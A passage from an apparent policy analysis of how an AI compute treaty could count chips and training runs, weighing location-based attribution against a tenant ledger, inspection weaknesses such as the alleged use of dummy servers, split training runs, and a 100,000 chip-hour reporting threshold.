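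The strongest objection to the combined design may be that it relies on records the cloud operator controls. Avellar and Grunewald concede that most of their methods depend to some degree on trusting the exporter or the owner of the chips. Counting hardware depends less on such trust, but inspectors could still be deceived. US prosecutors allege that three men linked to the server maker Super Micro used dummy servers with copied labels and serial numbers to hide that the real ones had gone to China. One of the men allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during an inspection. Inspectors should therefore switch chips on and verify their identity using their built-in cryptographic keys.

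*Party Autonomy in Determining the Law Applicable to Non-contractual Obligations* (2026), a paper on data transfers, argues that physical location matters less when cloud companies distribute servers and storage across many places. The argument is stronger for data than for compute, because a company can store copies or fragments of a file in several countries, but each chip is in only one country at a time.

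Split training runs are harder to handle. A territorial rule would give the right total for each country but miss a run that exceeded a treaty's ceiling only when its parts were added together. A treaty with a ceiling on training runs would therefore need run numbers even if it used a territorial rule. Inspectors could also miss sites that a state never declared. Avellar and Grunewald point out that the IAEA's early reliance on inspecting facilities contributed to its failure to detect Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme.

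Whether the tenant ledger is worth keeping depends mainly on what the limits are for, as with an open register of chips. A cap on the world's total holds whether the treaty counts the compute against State C or State D, and State C could raise the rent to recover the cost of the allowance used.

Attributing compute by location alone does not stop one state from getting ahead. Suppose that State D has an allowance of 20 million chip-hours for the 90 days and uses all of it at home. If its company rents another 12.96 million in State C, State D's real use is 65% above its allowance, but its account still balances.

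A compromise would be to count compute by location and record tenants only when they use a lot of it. With a threshold of 100,000 chip-hours in 90 days, most ordinary customers would stay out of the ledger. To hide a run above the MIRI ceiling, a company would have to split it among at least six tenants that nobody connected with one another.
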